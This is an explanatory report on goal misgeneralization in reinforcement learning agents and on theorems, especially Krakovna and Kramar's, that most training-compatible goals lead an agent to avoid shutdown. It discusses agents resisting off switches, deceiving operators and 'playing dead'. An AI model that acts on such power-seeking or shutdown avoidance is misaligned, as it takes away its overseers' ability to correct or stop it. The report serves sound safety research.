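# Whether trained agents with misgeneralized goals are likely to seek power

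## What is the question, and why does it arise?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learning system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though the feedback in its training was correct. Power-seeking is behaviour that keeps or increases a system's ability to affect the world, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, connected the two. It proved that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals consistent with an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. People disagree about whether this result tells us much about real systems, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for a trained agent to have a goal at all.

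### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to run and jump past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps, according to *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game.

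Theorists usually describe such an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the chances of moving from one state to another. A state in CoinRun is the layout of the level and the positions of the agent, the monsters and the coin at one moment. The actions are moves such as stepping right or jumping. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Here it is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen. The reward function gives each state a number. In the version of the game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the agent gets 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else.

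The discount factor γ, which is important later in this report, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, training favors a high value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. An agent with γ near 1 is called patient. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away is still worth about 9 of its 10 points, whereas with γ at 0.9 it would be worth less than a thousandth of a point.

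During training, the algorithm uses the reward function to adjust the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The CoinRun network receives only the screen as input, so deleting the reward function after training would not change how the agent plays. What the agent then pursues, if it pursues anything, depends on the weights that training produced. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended objective, the reward function used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward function the agent appears to optimize after training. Krakovna and Kramar also write the learned goal as a reward function, and allow it to differ from the training one. Using the same notation for both is convenient but makes them easy to confuse.

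### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different, program-generated CoinRun levels. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour throughout training, so the reward had never favoured one goal over the other.

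The researchers also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Because an agent on its way to the wall will sometimes bump into a coin by accident, they also worked out how often an agent would get a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests that the coin still influenced them somewhat.

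If so, the pull was weak. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and found that their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They too could fix the fault easily, since agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. But the fix is easy only for someone who already knows which feature to vary. Training on a hundred thousand different levels had not helped while the coin's position stayed the same, and Shah and colleagues say a core problem with this remedy is that it is hard to foresee every relevant kind of variation.

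The agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than simply going right. The training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead of a given state. Across 950 screen images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases in which an agent got that far. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the actor and one in the critic, which is an early reason to be careful about attributing a single goal to a trained agent.

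In their second example, keys-and-chests, the unintended goal started out as a means to the intended one. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. At test time the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent then went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it, and it occasionally wasted the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys displayed in its own inventory.

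### Defining the failure

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize a different reward function. To make "appearing to optimize" exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, that is, of a sequence of states and actions. On one explanation τ comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R, and its probability is

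p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

where η_agt(R) is the prior probability of R. On the other it comes from a "device", a fixed rule without any goal, and its probability p_dev(τ) is a similar sum over such rules. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The definition gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept walking to the goal's former location was an agent, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and otherwise wandered. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, as they concede, so the definition is more useful for clarifying what counts as an agent than for measuring it.

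Shah and colleagues, from whom the term "goal misgeneralization" comes, wanted a definition that would cover any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there, and they call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal or desire to pursue it. Krakovna and Kramar, however, assume in their proof that training gives the agent a goal in the form of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. Examples that meet Shah and colleagues' definition therefore do not, on their own, show that this assumption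 holds.

Both definitions exclude two more familiar problems, incompetence and goal misspecification. An incompetent agent has lost its capabilities, so it gets stuck or acts at random, and the worst to expect from it is an accident. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters. If a system plans ahead using a model of its environment, a better model will usually reduce failures of competence, but if the system also judges outcomes by a skewed standard, better planning makes it more effective at bringing about the wrong outcomes. In goal misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to score well by putting a bucket over its head. The CoinRun agent,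 by contrast, scores badly even though its reward function is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to make this point, since the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin.

We cannot tell from the early papers how often goal misgeneralization happens outside demonstrations. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that such examples reveal little about how likely it is. At least one of their cases was unplanned. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. Thorstad doubts that the toy cases carry over to language models, since any of these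 models can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That is a fair worry about keys and chests, but a system that can explain an error may still make it.

Later work has been more systematic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes the worst-case expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Existing regret-based methods do not always reach that minimum, but they were less prone to the failure than standard training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in 276 new environments, each with a choice between two objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, one score per object was enough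 to predict which object an agent would choose more often, although nothing in training had required such consistency. Orderly preferences in unfamiliar situations therefore seem to be common, at least in small agents.

### Why power comes into it

The argument that agents with the wrong goals might seek power relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, serve many different final goals. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, and Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012 in the form most writers now cite. Thorstad quotes Bostrom as saying that certain "instrumental values" raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

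Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would be useful for most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The first claim is hard to deny for survival, but a forecast about trained agents needs the second, which depends on what else the agent values and whether it pursues goals in the way the argument assumes.

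Shutdown is a good starting point for proofs about power-seeking. An agent that is off can do nothing more towards any goal, so staying on is one of the most general means of pursuing goals. Shutdown is also easy to represent in an MDP. It is a terminal state, meaning one the agent cannot leave, and the agent chooses between the action that leads there and all its other actions. The model doesn't need to include other people, money or influence, or define how much power is too much. The choice also illustrates what theorists tend to mean by power, which is keeping options open, because shutting down closes off every other future, while the other actions leave at least some available.

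The drawback of this simplicity is that "shutdown avoidance" covers both mild and severe behaviour. It means only choosing an action other than shutting down when shutting down is available, so an agent that ignores an off switch and keeps working counts just as much as one that deceives its operators or disables the switch. Evidence of the mild behaviour is relevant to the severe kind, since people correct faulty systems largely by switching them off, but the two are very different.

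### Probable and predictive

The word "goal" is also a source of difficulty. In 2023 Rohin Shah, first author on DeepMind's goal misgeneralization paper, proposed a test for any argument that appeals to an AI system's "objective". The argument's notion of an objective should be probable, meaning there is good reason to expect future systems to have an objective of that kind. It should also be predictive, meaning that knowing the objective tells us how the system will behave in new situations. Shah thought the notions available at the time each met only one of these conditions.

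An agent's objective can be defined in at least three ways, and each has a problem. The first definition is the reward function used in training. Every agent trained by reinforcement learning has an objective in this sense, but it would lead us to expect the CoinRun agent to fetch the coin when the coin is moved, and the agent runs past it. The second is any reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Such functions are easy to find, but there are too many of them. "Get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training behaviour, but they reward different behaviour once the coin moves. The third applies if the network explicitly searches for actions that score well on some simple measure, which is then the objective. Knowing that measure would tell us a great deal about what the agent would do in new situations, but Shah saw no strong argument that deep learning produces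 networks built like this. Shah still found the arguments for power-seeking plausible enough to justify work on the problem, but too weak to be confident that disaster follows by default.

The title of Krakovna and Kramar's paper is a reply to this test. They argue that many goals fit an agent's behaviour in training, and that these goals can differ on nearly everything else the agent should do in a new situation while mostly implying that it should not shut down.

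That is a surprising claim to base on examples like CoinRun. An agent that has learned to run right instead of fetching the coin is harmless. It gathers no resources and resists nobody, and when it reaches a wall it fails to score. Why would having the wrong goal make an agent likely to seek power?

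## What had been proved about power-seeking before training was considered?

The first theorems on this subject left out training and did not consider where an agent's reward function came from. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took an environment as given and worked out which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have in it. They concluded that the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment and can be found by counting. This was a reply to sceptics, who had argued that people who expect machines to want power are projecting human instincts onto them.

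### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A person in restraints has little power in this sense, because restraints make almost any goal harder to achieve.

In an MDP, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent can do by a reward function R from a state s. It is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s. Averaging this over many reward functions shows how useful the state is for goals in general. With two adjustments, the formula is

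POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over whichever distribution of reward functions one chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Their main example is a junction with three exits. One exit leads straight to shutdown. The other two lead through a hallway to a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has two spots, and the agent can move back and forth between them. It can also stay permanently at either spot in the right room, but at only one in the left room.

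Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and at random between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the shutdown state's reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. In the right room, the agent can go to whichever spot has the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER is 2/3. In the left room, the agent can stay in only one of the spots, and if the other has the higher reward, the agent can be there only every other step. The POWER of the spot where it can stay is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

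These numbers depend on the distribution over goals. If we were certain that the agent's only goal was to shut down, shutdown would have the highest POWER of any state. To show that the right room is better for most goals, Turner and colleagues needed a way to count goals without first guessing which ones the agent is likely to have.

### Shuffling the rewards

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by shuffling its values among the states. For example, if a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, its orbit consists of every function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. The junction environment has eight states (the junction, shutdown, and a hallway and two spots on each side), so this orbit has eight members.

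Turner and colleagues say that an action is better than another for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many functions make it strictly better as make it strictly worse. This is weaker than it sounds, because a tie is enough. Of the eight functions just described, three make it best to go left, three make it best to go right, and two make both equally good. But the definition is also demanding, because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so the tendency cannot reverse for any special family of goals.

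To prove that going right is better than going left for most reward functions, pair the left hallway with the right one and each spot on the left with its counterpart on the right. Everything the agent can do on the left then has an equivalent on the right, which is what the authors mean when they say that the right side contains a copy of the left. Now take a reward function R that makes going left strictly better, and let R′ be the function we get by exchanging the rewards within each pair. Write left(R) for the most the agent can earn by going left under R, and so on. Then

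right(R′) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R′).

The first inequality holds because, under R′, the agent can earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left under R. The last holds because anything the agent could earn on the left under R′ is available on the right under R. So going right is strictly better under R′. Different functions R lead to different functions R′, so no orbit can contain more functions that favour left than functions that favour right. The agent can also stay at the second spot in the right room, an option with no counterpart on the left, so some orbits contain strictly more functions that favour right.

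### Why most goals count against shutdown

Few realistic environments contain exact copies like these. Turner and colleagues need much less symmetry if the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Rewards collected along the way don't affect this average, which depends only on the state where the agent settles or the cycle of states it ends up repeating. They prove that, for any single state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, provided there is at least one other state where the agent could stay.

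This means very little for an ordinary state. A robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but it may still pass through. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it can only end up somewhere else by never entering. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent has other places to settle, then for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids shutdown.

The paper applies this to Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. It keeps the game's rules but drops its scoring. If a ghost is waiting on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave open thousands of ways for the game to end up. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the real score and need not reward survival itself.

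The theorem applies only when γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues did not prove that avoiding shutdown is also optimal for most reward functions at those values, and left this to future work.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also warns that seeking power is not always optimal. For example, an agent might be on a one-way street with three stops, the last of which is shutdown. It can wait at a stop or move on, and waiting at the first stop keeps all three futures open. With random rewards and a very patient agent, that stop has a POWER of 3/4 and the next one has a POWER of 2/3. Yet staying at the first stop is best only if it has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. The paper contains an example with the same numbers. The title's claim fails in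 cases like this, but it does hold at forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. The paper suggests that such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

### Agents that do not optimize

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not tell us much about them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting works without this assumption. They simplify Pac-Man to three possible endings, in which the player runs into a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and can reach the fruit only by surviving. Suppose that the player's goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order. There are six possible orders:

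| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

We can turn each goal for which the ghost is best into two goals for which a fruit is best, by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's. Survival is therefore best for four of the six goals.

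Much the same happens if the player is bad at getting what it values. A player that always picks the worst ending by its own standard also chooses a fruit in four of the six cases. A player that usually picks the best ending but sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to choose a fruit than the ghost in four of the six. A satisficer, which picks at random among all endings worth at least 3, always takes a fruit in two cases and is equally likely to take a fruit or the ghost in the other four.

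Turner and Tadepalli trace this to a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if shuffling its reward function, or another setting that controls it, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. A player that always runs into the ghost, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected value of the available outcomes is retargetable, as long as the larger set of outcomes contains copies of the smaller one.

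Even a player that ignores its values and picks an ending at random will usually survive, since two of the three endings are fruit. A player that pressed buttons at random would soon be killed. The paper compares this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Like all the other players, the one that picks at random has to be skilled enough to reach the ending it picks.

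### The counting theorem

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as the ghost on one side and the two fruits on the other, and let θ be the setting that controls the agent's choice. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit, we can find n shuffles with the following properties:

- Whenever a setting θ makes A more likely than B, all n shuffled versions of θ make B more likely than A.
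- The shuffled versions are all among the settings under consideration.
- Two different shuffles never lead to the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

To see why, suppose that k settings in an orbit favour A. Applying one of the shuffles to them gives k different settings that favour B, since a shuffle never turns two settings into one. Each further shuffle gives k more, and by the last condition none of them repeats an earlier one. All n shuffles together give nk settings that favour B, so at most one setting in n + 1 favours A. In the Pac-Man table, two rows favour the ghost and there are two shuffles, which gives the four rows that favour a fruit.

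Turner and colleagues had left open whether an environment with more options produces a stronger tendency, and this theorem shows that it does. For the junction environment, they had proved only that avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least half of every orbit. The agent can stay permanently in four states: shutdown, one spot on the left and two on the right. We can swap shutdown's reward with that of each of the other three, so n is 3 and the guarantee rises from one half to three quarters. It could rise much further in richer environments. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

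### Montezuma's Revenge

All these results depend on what we count as an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps. At the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that only going down keeps the player alive. If the reward depends only on this first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour "down". If the reward depends on what happens much later, most reward functions favour "down", because a dead player can reach hardly any of the later outcomes. The tendency to survive therefore applies to agents that choose actions for their distant results.

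The next results concern whether an agent will leave the first room. The first is for an ideal agent whose reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Leaving the room gives access to far more possible screens than staying, with different rooms, scores and combinations of items. If there are n times as many, then at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit favour leaving as favour staying. A similar result has been proved for a more ordinary reward, in which the agent gets a fixed, positive number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, so at least three times as many ways of shuffling the points among the four items favour leaving as favour staying.

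For agents that have to learn the game, the argument is informal. DQN, an algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published tests, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never even reached the first key. If so, DQN never receives points for any item, so changing how many points each item is worth can't affect what it learns or get it out of the first room. In this respect, it is not retargetable.

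An algorithm good enough to explore three more rooms would find a sword. If the agent stayed in the first room because a key was worth more, swapping the point values of keys and swords would make it leave. Go-Explore, a method that solved the game, is probably even easier to redirect, since it can find most of what is in the level.

The authors infer from these cases that stronger training methods are generally more retargetable. A training method is useful if it can teach an agent many different tasks, which is close to what retargetability means. They conclude that once reinforcement learning is capable enough, the agents it trains will tend to seek power in the real world. On their account, the only reason agents at the time did not seek power was that they could not learn such complicated behaviour.

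Turner and Tadepalli prove the counting theorem, its application to many decision rules, and the results about ideal agents in the game. They also prove that a very simple learner, which tries different first moves and then picks the one that seems best, is retargetable. They acknowledge that the link between stronger training and greater retargetability is speculation. The DQN example partly supports this link by showing that nobody can redirect an agent towards outcomes it never discovers, but it doesn't show that every agent that explores well will be easy to redirect.

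They also speculate that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside their networks, and that different reward functions would give them different goals. Shuffling the training reward probably can't change what an agent does far outside its training unless something like this is true.

### The limits of counting all goals

Both papers caution that they do not prove that advanced AI systems will seek power. The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. The counting theorem does not require optimality or a finite environment, but the paper that proves it says it is unclear how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. That paper adds that its results are no cause for concern if the agent is aligned with human interests or if its decision-making is not retargetable.

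Keeping one's options open is also not the same as taking power from people. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower other agents. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, brings the two papers together and still lists this as an open problem.

The dissertation also qualifies the forecast about trained agents, which holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote to their paper that capable training methods do not necessarily produce such policies. This doubt later led Turner to reject this whole approach.

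The counting is also open to question because it gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members are more likely to occur in practice than others. AI designers usually try to write a good reward function, and they do not assign a separate number to every state. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a typical function that did so would look like random noise to a human. Thorstad and others have since criticized the counting.

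A further problem is that the theorems cover all reward functions, while training selects among them. A CoinRun agent can do well in training if its goal is to get the coin or to go right, but not if its goal is to jump into the first monster it meets. If we shuffle the rewards of "go right" among all the states of the game, most of the resulting goals would have made the agent fail in training. The goals that fit successful training may therefore be a tiny and unusual part of each orbit, and the theorems don't rule out that most of these goals favour shutting down.

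## How does the DeepMind proof get from training to shutdown avoidance?

The earlier theorems count all reward functions, but training eliminates most of them. Krakovna and Kramar therefore look at what training leaves undecided. An agent's behaviour in training limits how its goal can rank outcomes in the situations it met there. If that behaviour doesn't limit the rewards of states the agent never visited, we can still shuffle those rewards and count the results.

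Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem allows such a restricted count, as long as shuffling a goal in the chosen set always gives another goal in the set. Krakovna and Kramar choose the set of goals that fit the agent's training. They then have to find shuffles that stay within this set and turn any goal favouring shutdown into one that favours avoiding it.

### Goals that fit the training

The proof concerns an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every visited state, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that function.

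If the agent learned to behave optimally in training, this set contains the reward function its designers used and every other function that makes the same actions optimal. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the set with CoinRun, where the coin was at the right-hand end of the level in every visited state, so both "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" belong to it. Their definition also admits much odder goals. For example, a goal could reward getting the coin if the coin is at the end of the level, but reward standing still at the start if the coin is anywhere else. Training could not rule out this goal because the coin was at the end of every training level.

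Researchers had met a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour but, as Langosco and colleagues point out, cannot always identify the true one. In one of their experiments, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" required the same route in every training maze, so both goals are training-compatible, but they require different routes in the new mazes.

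Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of the goals in the set and acts optimally for that goal in any new state. Its behavior there therefore depends on which goal it has learned.

### A new state with an off switch

The agent now enters a state it has never visited, which we call the new state. One of its actions there is to shut down, which always leads to a terminal state, "off". Its other actions lead to other states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no state has a negative reward, so the agent is never penalized for continuing to run.

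They also assume that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. CoinRun meets this condition. The coin doesn't move during a level, so an agent that starts a level with the coin in the middle can never reach a state with the coin at the end. The agent can get from the new state to the off state, so the condition implies that it was never in the off state during training. Its training behaviour therefore provides no evidence about how much reward its goal gives to that state.

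This condition keeps the shuffles inside the goal set. Exchanging the rewards of two states beyond the new state doesn't change the rewards the agent's training runs would have earned, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible after any such exchange. Their conclusion leaves aside possible detours, in which an action the agent never took in training would have led from a visited state into the new region. A large enough reward there could make the detour better than what the agent did.

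The setting therefore involves a drastic change between training and use. Krakovna later studied small changes instead. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a small change in its environment. Suppose that every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a designated safe state, such as shutdown, in fewer than 100 steps on average. They proved that, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin gets there in fewer than 101 steps, provided that it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape. If a change creates such a state, the agent may never shut down, however small the change. Their result requires that we know the reward function the agent is close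 to optimizing, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's proof is about an agent whose goal we don't know.

### Counting visits

The proof compares the off state with recurrent states, which are states that some policy is certain to return to after leaving. In a building whose doors all open both ways, every room is recurrent. A room is not recurrent if the agent can enter it only by falling through a trapdoor and has no way back up.

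To collect the reward of a recurrent state x repeatedly, the agent has to reach x from the new state and then keep returning to it. Krakovna and Kramar show that if one policy is certain to reach x and another is certain to keep returning to it, a single policy can do both. The agent follows the returning policy in every state from which that policy is certain to lead to x, and the reaching policy everywhere else. Starting from the new state, it either reaches x under the reaching policy or first enters a state where it switches to the returning policy, which also leads it to x. From then on, it stays in states where it follows the returning policy, so it keeps returning to x.

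The next quantity measures how much these repeated visits are worth. The expected discounted visit count of x is

N = E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) · 1(s_t = x)],

where t = 1, 2, 3, … counts the steps after the agent's choice in the new state, s_t is the agent's state at step t, and 1(s_t = x) equals 1 if that state is x and 0 otherwise. A visit on the first step adds 1 to the count, a visit on the second adds γ, a visit on the third adds γ², and so on. Multiplying N by the reward of x gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from its visits to x.

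If the agent can enter x on the first step and stay there, N is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If it first arrives on the third step and can return only every second step after that, N is γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, or γ²/(1 − γ²). The two counts compare as follows:

| γ | Enter on the first step and stay | Arrive on the third step, then return every second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
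| 0.99 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499 |

Krakovna and Kramar prove that the visit count of every reachable recurrent state grows without bound as γ approaches 1. The count is a sum whose terms are never negative and never shrink as γ rises, so the monotone convergence theorem lets us take the limit of each term separately and add up the results. In the limit, each visit adds 1 to the count, and an agent that is certain to keep returning makes infinitely many visits.

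The off state is different because Krakovna and Kramar count its reward only once. By contrast, in Turner and colleagues' junction example, an agent that had shut down kept receiving the shutdown state's reward at every step.

### The swap

Suppose that R is a training-compatible goal by which shutting down is strictly better than anything else the agent can do in the new state. Choose a recurrent state x within the agent's reach, and let R′ be the same goal with the rewards of the two states exchanged, so that R′(x) = R(off) and R′(off) = R(x). If the visit count N of x is greater than 1, then

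R(off) > N · R(x) ≥ R(x).

The left-hand side is what the agent earns by shutting down, and N · R(x) is the least it could earn by going to x and repeatedly returning. It may also collect rewards from other states along the way, but these cannot reduce the total, since no reward is negative. The first inequality holds because shutdown is the best choice under R, and the second because N is greater than 1. We can now compare the same two plans under R′:

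N · R′(x) = N · R(off) > R(off) > R(x) = R′(off).

Under the swapped goal R′, going to x and returning there earns at least the amount on the left, while shutting down earns only the amount on the right, so shutting down is no longer optimal. Some third plan may earn even more than going to x, but the best plan under R′ doesn't begin with shutting down.

The visit count has to be greater than 1 because a remote state is worth little to an impatient agent. At γ = 0.5, the state in the right-hand column of the table has a visit count of only one third. If a goal assigns a reward of 100 to off and 90 to this state, shutdown is worth 100 and the repeated visits are worth 30. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 90 and the visits about 33, so shutdown is still better. The state's count exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.71. Every reachable recurrent state has such a threshold, because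 its count grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that n recurrent states have visit counts above 1. Each can exchange its reward with the off state, which gives n different swaps. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also requires that two different swaps never produce the same goal, even if they start from different goals. This holds because the off state starts with a higher reward than any of the n recurrent states. After a swap with state x, x has the highest reward of the n, while a swap with a different state y would give y the highest reward, so the resulting goals must differ.

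The counting theorem therefore applies. Among the training-compatible goals in each orbit, at least n times as many favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, so avoidance is best for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that are not indifferent between the two. A goal is indifferent if, for instance, it assigns zero to every state the agent can reach from the new state. Krakovna and Kramar state the fraction for the training-compatible set without mentioning ties, but the theorem they use counts only goals that strictly favour one option.

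The strength of the guarantee depends on the environment. With a single qualifying state, it is one half, which a coin toss would also satisfy. For a robot that can drive back and forth among 99 positions, it is 99%, provided γ is high enough for every position to qualify. The result also covers values of γ below 1, which Turner and colleagues had left to future work, although the two papers treat the reward for being off differently.

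### Twenty-four goals

The following example is not from the paper. From the new state, the agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, A, B and C. Once it enters a room, it stays there. Its goal assigns rewards of 100, 5, 2 and 0 points to shutdown and the three rooms, one reward to each, so there are 24 possible goals. All 24 give the same rewards to the states visited in training, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour in training which goal it has.

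At γ = 0.9, each room has a visit count of 10. Shutting down is therefore worth the reward of the off state, while entering a room is worth ten times the reward of that room. Here is one goal that favours shutdown, followed by its three swapped versions:

| Goal | Off | A | B | C | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | Shut down |
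| Off and A swapped | 5 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | Enter A |
| Off and B swapped | 2 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | Enter B |
| Off and C swapped | 0 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | Enter C |

Six of the 24 goals give 100 points to the off state and distribute the other three rewards among the rooms in different ways. The best room is then worth 50, so shutdown is optimal. The three swaps turn these six goals into the other 18, for which entering a room is optimal. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three quarters of the goals, which is the theorem's lower bound when n is 3.

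At γ = 0.9, each of the four options is best for six goals, so we can say that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, and with equal confidence that it will probably not enter room A. Shutdown stands out because we compare the one off state with all three rooms together. We have no idea which room the agent will choose, but it keeps running in any of them.

Shutdown becomes less attractive as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.95 the visit count is 20, so a room with 5 points is worth as much as a single reward of 100. Above 0.95 the room is worth more, and avoiding shutdown is best for all 24 goals, with each room best for eight of them. Shutdown stops being best for the last six goals because a room gives its reward at every step, while shutdown gives its reward only once. If the off state's reward also recurred at every step, as in the work of Turner and colleagues, shutdown would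 remain best for six of the 24 goals however high γ was.

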